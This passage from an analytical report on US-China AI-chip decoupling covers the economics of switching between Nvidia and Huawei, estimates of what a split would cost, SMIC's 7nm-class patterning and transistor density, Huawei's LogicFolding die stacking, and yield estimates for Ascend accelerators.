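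When the ban ends, going back to Western chips would save the company $20 million a year. The company plans three years ahead, so it will pay up to $60 million to switch. It therefore goes back after a one-year ban, when conversion costs $20 million, but stays with the weaker chips after a five-year ban, when conversion costs $100 million.

In general, the company returns only if

*D* × *H* > *c* × *t*,

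where *D* is the yearly saving, *H* is the number of years it expects to enjoy that saving, *c* is the conversion cost it adds each year, and *t* is the length of the ban in years. The break-even ban lasts *D* × *H* / *c* years, and the company stays with Huawei after any longer one.

| Assumptions (all illustrative) | Break-even length of ban |
|---|---|
| As above | 3 years |
| Nvidia's cost advantage doubles to $40 million a year | 6 years |
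| Shared software cuts the added conversion cost to $5 million a year | 12 years |
| The company expects a new ban one year after the first one ends | 1 year |

The last row matters for American policy, which has changed several times. A company that doesn't expect Nvidia's access to last has little reason to return to Nvidia's chips, even if they are better and the current rules allow it.

The example leaves out the option of using both platforms, which large companies can afford. It also treats each buyer separately, although one company's choice affects the software available to others. If enough Chinese companies write software for Huawei's chips, even a company that never left Nvidia might have reason to switch.

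### Why the industry might stay whole

The high fixed costs of chipmaking favor a single world market. A leading-edge factory costs more than $20 billion, which its owner has to recover from as many customers as possible. BCG's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* estimates that making every major region self-sufficient would have taken about $1 trillion in extra upfront investment and raised chip prices by 35 to 65 percent. Tom's Hardware's *Industry Study Details Semiconductor Industry Globalization Problem* says the extra running costs would have been $45 billion to $125 billion a year, compared with industry-wide profits of $126 billion in 2019.

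Two blocs would need far less duplication than that, and the industry has grown a lot since 2019. BCG expects companies to spend about $3 trillion on research and equipment over ten years. So a supplier split would be expensive but affordable, particularly for governments that see it as a security matter.

Suppliers that sell to both sides also hold the industry together. American AI companies rely on foreign factories, memory and machines, and on Japanese specialty chemicals, as the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* notes. Chinese factories use many of the same suppliers where the controls allow it. Natalucci and Rebucci (2026) think China is probably still five to ten years from making the design software or EUV machines it would need to be technologically independent. They add that other countries also need China, which limits how far Washington can push it out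 of the supply chain.

Product compatibility depends largely on software. Most AI developers write in a common framework such as PyTorch, which translates general instructions into commands for a particular chip. A developer who works only at that level may need to change just a few lines to move from CUDA to CANN. Most of the work in converting is adapting code that engineers have tuned by hand for one chip and tracking down errors after the move.

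American companies have shown that developers can leave CUDA. *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*, a 2025 commentary in Just Security, notes that Anthropic began on Nvidia's GPUs but moved most of its computing to other chips, mainly Amazon's and Google's. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, also moved from Nvidia's chips to Google's own. The commentary argues that if these companies could switch without political pressure, Chinese companies probably can too.

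Huang disputed the comparison in *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that moving a model to other chips takes a lot of work, and that buyers in the Middle East or in poorer countries want models that run well "out of the box". This is a fair objection, because Anthropic and Google can pay large teams to support several kinds of chip and most companies can't. The evidence therefore shows only that lock-in is weak for the biggest buyers, though they buy most of the chips.

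Finally, buyers tend to prefer the better chip. Chinese developers consistently say that a shortage of AI chips is their main constraint, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank. Huang says Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips because they are better. This preference can keep the market from splitting only if the US and Chinese governments let companies act on it, and neither fully does.

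### Earlier splits

The Soviet bloc had a largely separate computer industry for decades. Western governments restricted computer exports to it from around 1950, and Soviet engineers designed their own machines, many incompatible with one another. In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's System/360, largely so that the bloc could use software already written for IBM's computers. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, after IBM had announced its next generation.

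The Soviet case had both a supplier split and a customer split, but the products were deliberately compatible. It shows that a country with less software has good reason to copy the other side's platform, and Just Security reports that Huawei is investing in technology to make CUDA work on chips not made by Nvidia. But the Soviet case is a poor guide to how far China will fall behind, because Soviet computer makers worked in a planned economy with few demanding customers, while Chinese firms compete with one another and sell electronics all over the world.

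China's own third-generation (3G) mobile standard, TD-SCDMA, created a separate product without fully separate suppliers. The Chinese company Datang developed it with Siemens, and foreign firms supplied some of the equipment and phone chips. In January 2009 the government assigned the standard to China Mobile, the country's largest operator, while the two smaller operators used foreign standards. China Mobile had nearly 200 million 3G customers by the end of 2013, but hardly anyone abroad adopted TD-SCDMA. Chinese operators then moved to the international 4G standard, which included a variant that China had promoted.

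TD-SCDMA, China's own 3G phone standard, shows that a government can give an incompatible product a huge home market without making it successful abroad. The comparison with AI chips is limited because no embargo forced China to use TD-SCDMA, and nothing stopped it from adopting the standards used elsewhere. Travelers also benefit when phones share a standard, whereas a data center in Shanghai doesn't need the same chips as one in Texas.

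Huawei's phone software is a closer parallel. *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation* (Góes and Bekkers, 2022) uses it to illustrate what a technological separation could look like. American sanctions cut Huawei off from Google's version of Android, so it developed HarmonyOS. Early versions could still run Android apps, but the one Huawei released in October 2024, about five years after the cutoff, could not. Chip factories are much harder to replace than software, so hardware may take longer to split.

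### What a split would cost

Estimates of the income lost to a split range from less than 1 percent to 12 percent, mainly because economists have modeled splits of very different sizes. Góes and Bekkers divide the world into an Eastern and a Western bloc and assume that countries learn from the goods they import. If nearly all trade between the blocs stops, real income by 2040 is 8 to 12 percent lower in the East and 1 to 8 percent lower in the West than it would otherwise have been. The East loses more because it can no longer learn from richer countries' products.

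When Góes and Bekkers restrict the split to electronic equipment, the losses fall to between 0.4 and 1.9 percent. They conclude that the losses from a split in one sector might be small enough for it to happen. Electronic equipment is a much broader category than AI chips, but their model has no neutral countries, and it predates the AI boom. If advanced AI raises productivity across the whole economy, losing access to good chips could do much more economic damage than the model implies.

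The losses also depend heavily on how many countries take part. *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling*, an IMF working paper by Cerdeiro, Eugster and colleagues (2021), simulates the near-total loss of trade in electronics, machinery and transport equipment, and finds losses of around 5 percent of GDP for many economies. In the model, the shift of workers and capital into less productive industries would alone lower China's potential output by 0.6 percent if China stopped trading these goods only with the United States. The loss would be 3.9 percent if it stopped trading them with all the advanced economies of the OECD and other countries had to choose a side.

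Cerdeiro and colleagues warn that incompatible standards could make such losses hard to reverse, which is the lock-in argument applied to whole countries. But they don't model government programs to replace foreign technology, so they may overstate the long-run cost to China.

The cost of a small retreat from trade may also be a poor guide to the cost of a complete break. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026), which models barriers to the flow of capital, estimates that moderate fragmentation costs 0.42 to 1.02 percent of lifetime consumption. In its main scenario, extreme fragmentation costs about five times as much. Radio Free Asia's *IMF chief* reports a figure of 7 percent of world output from the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, but that figure is for the whole world economy splitting into two blocs.

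ITIF estimates that losing the entire Chinese market would cut American chip firms' yearly revenue by about $77 billion and their research spending by $14 billion, compared with 2024. After five years, their share of the world market would be 38 percent instead of 48 percent. An older BCG estimate, cited in CSIS's *The Costs of U.S.-China Semiconductor Decoupling*, put the loss at 37 percent of revenue.

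ITIF's results support the acceleration case less than they first appear to. Chinese firms gain only about $9 billion of the $77 billion, while South Korean firms gain $21 billion, because ITIF assumes that South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Europe keep selling to China and divides the lost sales by existing market share. It therefore estimates the cost of an American withdrawal alone, not of a split between China and America's allies.

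### The "American stack" argument

Many Americans who worry about a split want other countries, including China, to keep using American technology. They call this technology the "American stack", meaning the layers that AI needs, from chips and programming tools to models and applications.

Huang argues that if Chinese developers use Nvidia's chips, their models will run best on those chips. Many Chinese models are open, so anyone can download and run them, and countries that adopt them will want American hardware. If Chinese developers use Huawei's chips instead, the same process will help Huawei sell abroad. "The platform that wins the AI developers wins AI," Huang said, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO takes a shot at U.S. policy*. He told Patel that half of the world's AI developers are in China.

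Patel doubted that this would give Huawei a lasting advantage. He argued that good engineers could adapt a Chinese model to Nvidia's chips, and that Huawei's 7nm-class chips would have to compete abroad with far more advanced ones. He also pointed out that years of selling Teslas and iPhones in China hadn't prevented strong Chinese competitors. Huang replied that people can easily change their brand of car, while computing platforms such as Intel's x86 processors are very hard to replace.

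Just Security compares AI chips to generators. A company that sells a generator doesn't control what the buyer does with the power, and the buyer can later switch to another brand. A power utility has more lasting influence because it can raise the price or cut off the supply. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* adds that using American chips doesn't make people use American models. Alibaba's Qwen became the world's most popular family of open models in September 2025, and many of its users are Western companies running it on American chips. This counts against the idea that the whole technology stack spreads together, though Nvidia still benefits.

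Huang's argument also depends on strong lock-in, because otherwise Chinese companies may buy Nvidia's chips for a few years and then leave. But if lock-in is very strong, companies that have already moved to Huawei won't come back, and renewed sales will achieve little. His argument works best if many Chinese developers still depend on CUDA and would stay with it if supply were reliable. He told Patel that it was "not too late".

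Supporters of the controls accept some separation to keep computing power away from China. Amodei compared selling China advanced chips to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026). McGuire warns that looser controls would, for the first time, let China build AI data centers around the world that compete with American ones. He thinks American chip sales could help China win the foreign customers that Huang wants to keep.

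The research firm Rhodium Group describes a similar choice in *Back to the Future*. Washington could sell more to China in the hope of deepening its dependence, or it could tighten controls and try to confine Huawei to its home market while tying the rest of the world to American AI infrastructure. Both plans require foreign buyers to accept dependence on the United States. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Rhodium criticizes the assumption that governments will readily give up sovereignty for American technology.

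Caixin Global expects hardware to split because governments can count chips and stop shipments, but it thinks AI models will keep crossing borders because nobody can recall them after release. The world would then pay for two sets of hardware without either side getting the security it wanted. Just Security proposes that American companies rent computing power to foreign customers instead of selling them chips. The United States would keep the revenue and could cut off the service later, but a Chinese government worried about dependence would have at least as much reason to refuse.

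## How close SMIC's best process comes to the leading ones

The slowdown and acceleration cases conflict most directly on whether SMIC can get past 7nm-class processes without EUV machines. SMIC publishes very little about its advanced processes, so most of the evidence comes from laboratories that buy Huawei's phones, cut open the chips and measure them.

The results matter for AI chips too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, says SMIC makes the logic dies of Huawei's current Ascend 950 on N+3, the same process used for the latest phone chips.

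### From N+1 to N+3

In 2022, analysts identified SMIC's first 7nm-class process, N+1, in a Bitcoin-mining chip. Such chips are an easy first product because they repeat one small circuit many times. In August 2023, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, found N+2 in the processor of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. N+2 was a more serious achievement because that processor, the Kirin 9000S, combines general processor cores, graphics and an AI unit on one die.

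SMIC's N+2 process was still a step backward for Huawei, because TSMC had made Huawei's previous flagship phone chip on a 5nm process in 2020. N+2 is reportedly a close copy of TSMC's older N7 process, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*.

Huawei then used N+2 for more than two years. TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) showed that the processor in the folding laptop Huawei launched in May 2025 was also made on N+2, despite rumors that it was a 5nm-class chip. The next process, N+3, appeared late that year in the Kirin 9030 family, which powers the Mate 80 phones. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes N+3 as a scaled-down version of SMIC's 7nm technology. Huawei's newest phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro of September 2026, appears to combine a die made on N+3 with one made on N+2.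 No teardown has yet found an SMIC process denser than N+3.

### Printing 32-nanometer lines with 193-nanometer light

Much of a chip consists of parallel lines, and engineers describe them by their pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. The finest pitch that a scanner can print in one exposure is

pitch = 2 × *k* × *λ* / *NA*,

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light, *NA* measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and *k* can't go below 0.25. The best DUV scanners have a wavelength of 193 nanometers and an *NA* of 1.35, so their theoretical limit is about 72 nanometers. In practice it is nearer 80.

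The transistors in N+3 need much finer lines than that. Their current flows through fins, thin upright ridges of silicon, about 32 nanometers apart. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (2026), Ahmad and Wagner of SemiAnalysis worked out how SMIC probably makes them:

1. A scanner prints lines at a pitch of 128 nanometers, which is easy for a DUV machine. These lines are temporary.
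2. Another machine coats the tops and sides of the lines with a thin film.
3. An etching machine removes the film from every horizontal surface, which leaves a thin wall on each side of each line.
4. A further etch removes the original lines. Two walls now stand where there was one line, so the pitch is 64 nanometers. This is double patterning.
5. The factory repeats steps 2 to 4, using the walls as the new temporary lines. The pitch falls to 32 nanometers, and the result is quadruple patterning.
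6. The factory etches the pattern into the silicon, then uses more exposures to cut away the pieces that the design doesn't need.

Ahmad and Wagner had to infer the 128-nanometer starting pattern, because the temporary lines leave no trace in a finished chip. In the processor cores, the spacing between pairs of fins alternated between 78 and 88 nanometers, which a more complicated starting pattern could also have produced. They chose 128 because a single 32-nanometer grid also fits the differently arranged fins in one of the chip's memory circuits.

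An EUV machine can print lines about this fine in one exposure. Without one, SMIC has to run each wafer through many more machines, and each extra cut needs its own mask (the plate that carries the pattern) and another pass through a scanner. A factory with a fixed number of machines therefore finishes fewer wafers, and each wafer costs more. heise online says N+3 is probably viable only with subsidies.

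Errors also build up. If a wall comes out slightly too thick, all the spaces that depend on it change. Ahmad and Wagner found that the finest wires in N+3 vary in width between 21.5 and 24 nanometers, a variation typical of quadruple patterning. Each later exposure must also line up with what is already on the wafer. According to heise online, a scanner that ASML may sell to China has an alignment accuracy of 1.6 nanometers, while ASML's latest DUV model is accurate to less than one. The gaps between the finest wires are only about 10 nanometers, so an error of 1.6 nanometers is about a sixth of the gap. More steps mean more chances for a defect, which lowers yield.

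### What the teardowns measured

SemiAnalysis published its measurements of N+3 in June 2026, the first public results from its teardown laboratory in Oregon. Ahmad and Wagner cut thin slices from a Kirin 9030 Pro in two perpendicular directions and examined them with an electron microscope. They did the same with the Helio G99, a cheap phone chip that TSMC makes for MediaTek on its N6 process. N6 is a useful comparison because it is also an improved 7nm-class process, but one for which TSMC could use EUV machines.

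The measurements center on the standard cell, a small rectangular block that designers use to build logic circuits. Its height and the spacing of its transistor gates largely determine how many transistors fit into a given area. Ahmad and Wagner converted these dimensions into a transistor density using a common industry formula that weights a simple logic gate at 60 percent and a larger circuit that stores one bit at 40 percent.

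| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Pitch of the lowest metal layer | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

Some of the N+2 figures follow from percentage changes that Ahmad and Wagner reported, and its density comes from scaling N+3's by cell size.

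SMIC's N+3 process is slightly denser than TSMC's N6, even though SMIC made it without EUV. SMIC achieved this partly by shrinking the cell in ways that TSMC didn't need for N6. For example, it places the electrical contact for each gate directly above the working part of the transistor, which makes the cell shorter but is harder to manufacture. The fins are also taller and narrower than TSMC's. But N+3 seems to offer designers only one kind of logic cell, while N6 has a compact version and a faster one.

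These results come from a few slices of one chip per process, and Ahmad and Wagner warn that the smallest dimensions are approximate. The microscope also can't show what wavelength of light printed a layer. SemiAnalysis sells teardowns and presents itself as a rival to TechInsights, so it has an interest in striking results. But both firms place N+3 behind TSMC's 5nm process, N5. TechInsights found it "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, and Ahmad and Wagner's figures put it about 18 percent below N5.

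TechInsights has not described N+3 entirely consistently. A week after the first report, *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described the process's performance as "approaching 5nm-class technology". The later *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, which reconstructs how SMIC patterned each layer, repeats that the process falls well short of commercial 5nm in scaling, so "improved 7nm" is the better description.

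SMIC's N+3 is much further behind the leading processes. Epoch AI puts TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin accelerators, at about 224 million transistors per square millimeter, twice the density of N+3. The ratio depends on which cells a designer picks. *MediaTek Dimensity 9500* (Kurnal, 2025) lists densities from 157 to 215 million for different cells in TSMC's N3 family, and the fastest cells are the least dense. A chip designed for speed may therefore be only about 40 percent denser on N3 than on N+3.

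TSMC began volume production of N7 in 2018 and of N6 in 2020. SMIC's rough equivalents appeared in phones in 2023 and 2025, about five years later each time. The lag didn't grow between the two, but TSMC had meanwhile moved on to processes that SMIC can't copy with the same machines.

### Why a tighter pitch doesn't make a better process

The most widely repeated finding from the SemiAnalysis teardown is that the lowest metal layer in SMIC's N+3 process has a pitch of 32.5 nanometers, compared with 36 in Intel's Panther Lake processors, which are made on its new 18A process. This led to headlines such as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*. Ahmad and Wagner themselves call the comparison cherry-picked.

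The lowest metal layer mostly connects transistors within a single cell. Finer wires there save space only if the designer uses them to shrink the cell, and SMIC used much of the gain to fit five wires across the cell where TSMC's N6 has four. So although SMIC's wires are packed 19 percent closer than TSMC's, its transistor density is only 5 percent higher. The extra wire makes cells easier to connect, which is useful when the layers above are also hard to pattern. Narrow wires also have higher resistance, which slows signals down.

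Intel needs fine wires less on this layer because 18A delivers power from the back of the chip. On other processes, power lines compete with signal wires for space. 18A can also print wires at a pitch of 32 nanometers, but Panther Lake relies heavily on Intel's faster, larger cells, which don't require it. Ahmad and Wagner found that N+3 is 38 percent less dense than Intel's compact cells.

On transistor density, N+3 is about 30 percent behind even Intel's larger cells. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* puts the Kirin 9030 Pro's density 10 percent above Panther Lake's, but the 10 percent is the difference in pitch.

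### How much of the speed gap comes from the process

According to Ahmad and Wagner, the Kirin 9030 Pro is about as fast as the best Android phones of three years earlier, and further behind in energy efficiency. In their starkest comparison, one of Apple's small, low-power cores does 20 percent more integer work on 1 watt than Huawei's fastest core does on 4.5 watts, making Apple's core 5.4 times as efficient.

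That ratio overstates the weakness of SMIC's process. Any core becomes less efficient as it nears its top speed, and Huawei was pushing its largest core hard, while Apple had designed its small one to save power. The large core in Apple's M1, which TSMC made on N5 in 2020, is a fairer comparison. It draws about 4.5 watts, the same as Huawei's, and is 57 percent faster.

A core's speed is the work it does per clock cycle multiplied by its clock rate. Work per cycle depends mainly on the design, while the clock rate a core can sustain at a given power depends heavily on the process. The M1 core is 1.57 times as fast as Huawei's and does 35 percent more work per cycle, so its clock rate is about 16 percent higher, and design explains more of the gap than clock rate does. Apple's recent M5 is about 2.7 times as fast as Huawei's core and does 60 percent more work per cycle, so its clock rate is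 about 70 percent higher, and the two factors matter about equally.

This split is only approximate, because a dense process leaves room for wider cores and bigger caches (small, fast memories next to the cores), which both raise the work done per cycle. Designers can also trade work per cycle for a higher clock. But Huawei's fastest core does about as much per cycle as an Arm design from 2021, so access to TSMC would make Huawei's phones faster, though not as fast as Apple's.

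Huawei's Kirin 9030 is made on N+3 and its predecessor, the 9020, on N+2, so comparing them helps isolate what the newer process added. The middle-sized core has almost the same design in both chips and shrank by about 22 percent. Its energy efficiency improved by 16 percent on one kind of arithmetic but fell by 7 percent on another. The smallest core became more efficient on both, but Huawei had also changed its design. Neither core could hold its rated top speed in the tests.

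Phone tests are an imperfect guide to AI accelerators, which spread work over thousands of simple arithmetic units and don't need one very fast core. The important results for an accelerator are how many units fit on a die and how much energy each uses, so Nvidia's twofold density advantage matters more than Apple's lead in clock speed.

### What N+4 and N+5 could add

SMIC can still make its cells smaller without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner estimated how far this could go by looking at the remaining dimensions. Because a cell's area is roughly its height *H* multiplied by the gate pitch *G*, density changes in proportion to 1/(*H* × *G*). Starting from the measured N+3 cell,

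density ≈ 113.4 × (228 × 57) / (*H* × *G*).

For TSMC's N6, with a height of 240 nanometers and a gate pitch of 57, this gives 107.7, the figure in the table above. For a possible N+4 with a height of 198 and a gate pitch of 54,

113.4 × 12,996 / 10,692 ≈ 138.

| Process | Cell height | Gate pitch | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+3, measured | 228 nm | 57 nm | 113 |
| SMIC N+4, estimated | 198 nm | 54 nm | 138 |
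| SMIC N+5, estimated | 170 nm | 53 nm | 164 |
| TSMC N3, densest cells | 143 nm | 48 nm | 215 |

SMIC has announced neither N+4 nor N+5 with these dimensions. They show what Ahmad and Wagner think is physically possible.

N+4 would match the density of TSMC's N5, but SMIC would find that density much harder to reach. The cell would lose one of its five wires, leaving designers less room for connections. The third metal layer, at 40 nanometers, is already at the limit of double patterning, and shrinking it to about 35 would require quadruple patterning. The second layer would probably need quadruple patterning too, unless SMIC gave up some of the wires there. SMIC would be using its most difficult patterning method on up to three metal layers instead of one, for a density gain of about 22 percent. Each change is plausible alone, but Ahmad and Wagner expect the combination to take longer and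 cost more than the move from N+2 to N+3.

N+5 would require a new kind of factory process, in which SMIC would thin the wafer and connect power to the transistors from the back, aligning the new wiring with structures on the front. The density would be close to that of Intel's larger 18A cells, but at a much higher cost.

Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to be the first AI chip made on N+4. It doesn't expect SMIC to get beyond 5nm-class density before 2030, because China's own EUV machines probably won't be ready. TSMC has been making N5 chips since 2020, so if N+4 products arrive only in 2028, SMIC's lag will have grown from five years to eight. That would support the slowdown case, although SMIC has already moved beyond its first 7nm process to N+3 without EUV.

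### Stacking transistors instead of shrinking them

Huawei's answer is to stack transistors. He Tingbo, who runs its semiconductor business, set out the idea in May 2026. *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (He, 2026) argues that chipmakers should measure progress by how long signals and calculations take, not by the size of transistors. Huawei calls this approach tau scaling, after the Greek letter (τ) the paper uses for this time. Shrinking transistors is one way to reduce that time, and shortening wires is another.

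Shorter wires help because a wire's delay depends on its resistance multiplied by its capacitance, the amount of charge needed to change its voltage by a given amount. Both grow with length, so the delay of a simple wire grows with the square of its length. He reports that wires in one test core became about 30 percent shorter, which would cut the delay of a simple wire by about half (0.7² = 0.49). Long wires on real chips have amplifiers along the way, so their delay falls by less, but shorter wires also need fewer amplifiers.

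Huawei's method for shortening them, called LogicFolding, stacks one die on another. AMD already sells processors with an extra cache die bonded to the main one, but Huawei divides a single circuit block, such as a processor core, between two dies. Copper pads spaced 1.5 micrometers apart join the dies face to face, close enough together for designers to treat the joint almost like another layer of wiring.

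The first product is the Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei announced on September 7, 2026. Huawei claims that the chip has 55 percent higher transistor density than the Kirin 9030 Pro and a top clock speed of 3.1 gigahertz, up from 2.75. It also says the fast processor cores use 41 percent less power at equal performance. According to TechSoda's summary of the second version of He's paper, shorter wires let the cores run at 0.9 volts instead of 1.1. Because switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, this change alone would save 1 − (0.9/1.1)², or 33 percent, which would explain part of the claimed power saving.

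Huawei advertised 42 percent better overall performance for the first phone with the chip. But TrendForce's *Huawei, Xiaomi Unveil New Foldables on Same Day* (2026) notes that the older phone in that comparison used the Kirin 9020, so the figure reflects the move from N+2 to N+3 as well as the stacking.

The first teardowns, in early October, gave mixed evidence on how much logic Huawei had stacked. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, describes an analysis by the Chinese video channel Geekerwan. The upper die, probably made on N+3, does most of the computing. The lower die, probably made on N+2, holds cache and input and output circuits. About 8 percent of its usable area goes to connections that pass through to the upper die. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes. Huawei divided each major block between the dies, with a core's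 caches directly beneath the units that use them. But Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, asks how much logic is stacked when the lower die is mostly cache. So far, the chip looks more like a finely divided version of AMD's cache stacking than two full layers of logic. He had called this first version deliberately conservative.

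### Why Huawei's density figures aren't comparable with a foundry's

Huawei says LogicFolding raised density from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimeter. The higher figure isn't directly comparable with TSMC's 224 million for N3P, because Huawei calculates density differently and counts two layers of transistors as one.

He's formula assumes two transistors for each gate position in a cell:

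density = 2 / (*G* × *H*).

For N+3, that is 2 / (57 nm × 228 nm), or about 154 million per square millimeter. The industry formula that Ahmad and Wagner used gives 113.4 million for the same cell, so Huawei's figures are about 36 percent higher before any stacking. Under the industry formula, 238 million becomes about 175 million, well below a single layer of N3P in its densest form.

Even the 175 million figure counts transistors on both dies but only the area of one. That is reasonable for a phone maker, which cares how much space a chip takes up, but it is a poor measure of SMIC's process. Ahmad and Wagner applied the same method to the MI450X, an AMD accelerator that stacks two TSMC dies, and got 460 million for 2026. On that basis, Huawei's target for 2031 is 295 million, which He gives as 400 million using her formula. Huawei calls the target equivalent to a foundry's 1.4nm-class process.

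Stacking also uses more silicon. Each die in the Kirin 9050 Pro measures about 120.65 square millimeters, according to *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The two dies total about 241 square millimeters, compared with about 140 for the single die in the Kirin 9030 Pro. LogicFolding needs extra wafers to add transistors to a package, because it doesn't fit more onto each wafer as a smaller process would. This is a serious drawback if wafers are scarce, and may be partly why Huawei put the chip only in the most expensive Mate 90 models. *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (Chu, 2026) lists the Kirin 9030 and 9035 for the cheaper ones.

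Opinions on the technique vary. Hutcheson (2026) wrote in *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law*, a commentary for TechInsights, that "there's little new here." IT之家 reports that the research firm Bernstein called the technique an underrated breakthrough and estimated that Huawei's phone chips are now about three years behind Apple's instead of four. Downing cites a Bloomberg report that Qualcomm will license the patents. This suggests that a leading foreign designer sees some value in them, although companies also buy licenses to avoid lawsuits. Hutcheson is right that other firms stacked dies first, but the lower voltage and higher clock speed are real benefits if independent tests confirm them.

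### When stacking reaches AI chips

The usual objection to stacked logic is heat, because two layers of working transistors must cool through one surface. Huawei's phone results weaken this objection. TechSoda reports that the new design takes up 62.5 percent of the previous area. If the fast cores shrank in the same proportion and used 41 percent less power, their heat per square millimeter fell by about 6 percent (0.59 / 0.625 ≈ 0.94). This holds only at equal performance, and the advantage disappears when Huawei uses the shorter wires to raise the clock speed. An AI accelerator is also harder to cool than a phone chip, since it uses hundreds of watts continuously and a phone chip uses only a few.

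He names other unsolved problems. Design software has to treat several dies as one circuit, and the two wafers in a stack can differ in speed because they come from separate production batches, or even different processes. She expects LogicFolding to reach Huawei's AI line around 2030, with the Ascend 990. Until then, Ascend chips will gain computing power mainly from more silicon in each package, with dies placed side by side or stacked in more conventional ways.

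Nvidia plans to stack logic too. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman generation in 2028, with at least two layers made on TSMC's 1.6nm-class A16 process. Counting both layers, Feynman would have more than 500 million transistors per square millimeter, against about 137 million for Huawei's Ascend 970 on N+4. Nvidia's AI chips would then go from about twice as dense as Huawei's to nearly four times as dense, two years before Huawei's first folded accelerator.

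## How many good chips Chinese factories can turn out

The computing power China can get from its own AI chips depends on both the transistor density of each die and the number of working dies its factories produce. Their output of working dies is the number of wafers they start, multiplied by the dies on each wafer and the share of those dies that work, called the yield. SMIC doesn't publish its yield or capacity for 7nm-class processes, so analysts have to estimate both.

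### Why smaller dies help so much

A dust particle or a broken wire can ruin a die. Suppose such defects land at random, with an average of *D* per square centimeter. A die of area *A* then catches *A* × *D* of them on average, and the chance that it catches none is

*Y* = exp(−*A* × *D*),

where *Y* is the yield. Doubling a die's area squares its yield: if 50 percent of dies work at one size, only 25 percent work at twice that size.

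Huawei's 2025 flagship chip, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimeters each, while the newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made the dies smaller to improve yield, because it expected to depend much more on SMIC for the new ones.

A 300-millimeter wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters. The number of whole dies that fit on it is roughly

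*N* = 70,700 / *A* − 942 / √(2*A*),

with *A* in square millimeters. The second term removes the incomplete dies around the edge. Combining the two formulas gives the following results for two illustrative defect rates, neither of which is a measurement of SMIC's process:

| | Ascend 910C die (665 mm²) | Ascend 950 die (400 mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Dies on a wafer | about 80 | about 143 |
| Working dies at 0.3 defects per cm² | 14%, or 11 | 30%, or 43 |
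| Working dies at 0.1 defects per cm² | 51%, or 41 | 67%, or 96 |

At the higher defect rate, 0.3 per square centimeter, one wafer provides enough working dies for five 910Cs or twenty-one 950s. The 950 contains 40 percent less logic silicon, so the total area of working dies is a fairer comparison than the number of chips. By that measure, the 950's smaller die gives Huawei 2.4 times as much usable silicon per wafer at 0.3 defects per square centimeter, but only 1.4 times as much at 0.1. Small dies therefore help most in a factory with many defects.

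The formula is only a rough guide. Real defects tend to cluster, which spares more large dies than the formula predicts. Designers can also switch off the faulty part of a die and sell the rest. Nvidia's main version of the H100, for example, uses 132 of the 144 processing blocks on its die. But a die without any fatal defect may still miss its target speed or voltage, and a badly aligned exposure can spoil a whole wafer.

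Defects ruin a much smaller share of phone chips because the chips are small. Epoch AI assumes a 70 percent yield for the 137-square-millimeter Kirin 9020 and calculates that an 800-square-millimeter die would yield only 12 percent at the same defect rate. If Huawei stacked dies in pairs without testing them first, about half of the phone-chip stacks would work, compared with only about 1 percent of the large-die stacks. This gives Huawei a good reason to try LogicFolding in phones years before using it in Ascend chips.

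### What outsiders know about SMIC's yield

The published yield figures come from journalists' unnamed sources and from bank analysts. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* covers an early report about the Ascend 910B, whose die Huawei also uses in the 910C. Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* relays a figure from the Financial Times. Wccftech reports estimates from two banks, Morgan Stanley (in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*) and Mizuho. Tom's Hardware cites Bloomberg for the yield of Cambricon, a Chinese rival of Huawei in AI chips.

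The last column below solves the yield formula for the defect rate, *D* = −ln(*Y*) / *A*, using the 665-square-millimeter die.

| Reported by | Date | Chip | Yield | Basis | Implied defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | 2024 | Ascend 910B | 20% | Press report | 0.24 |
| Tsai and Li | February 2025 | Ascend 910C | Nearly 40% | Industry sources | 0.14 |
| Wccftech | 2025 | Ascend 910 series | About 30% | Mizuho estimate | 0.18 |
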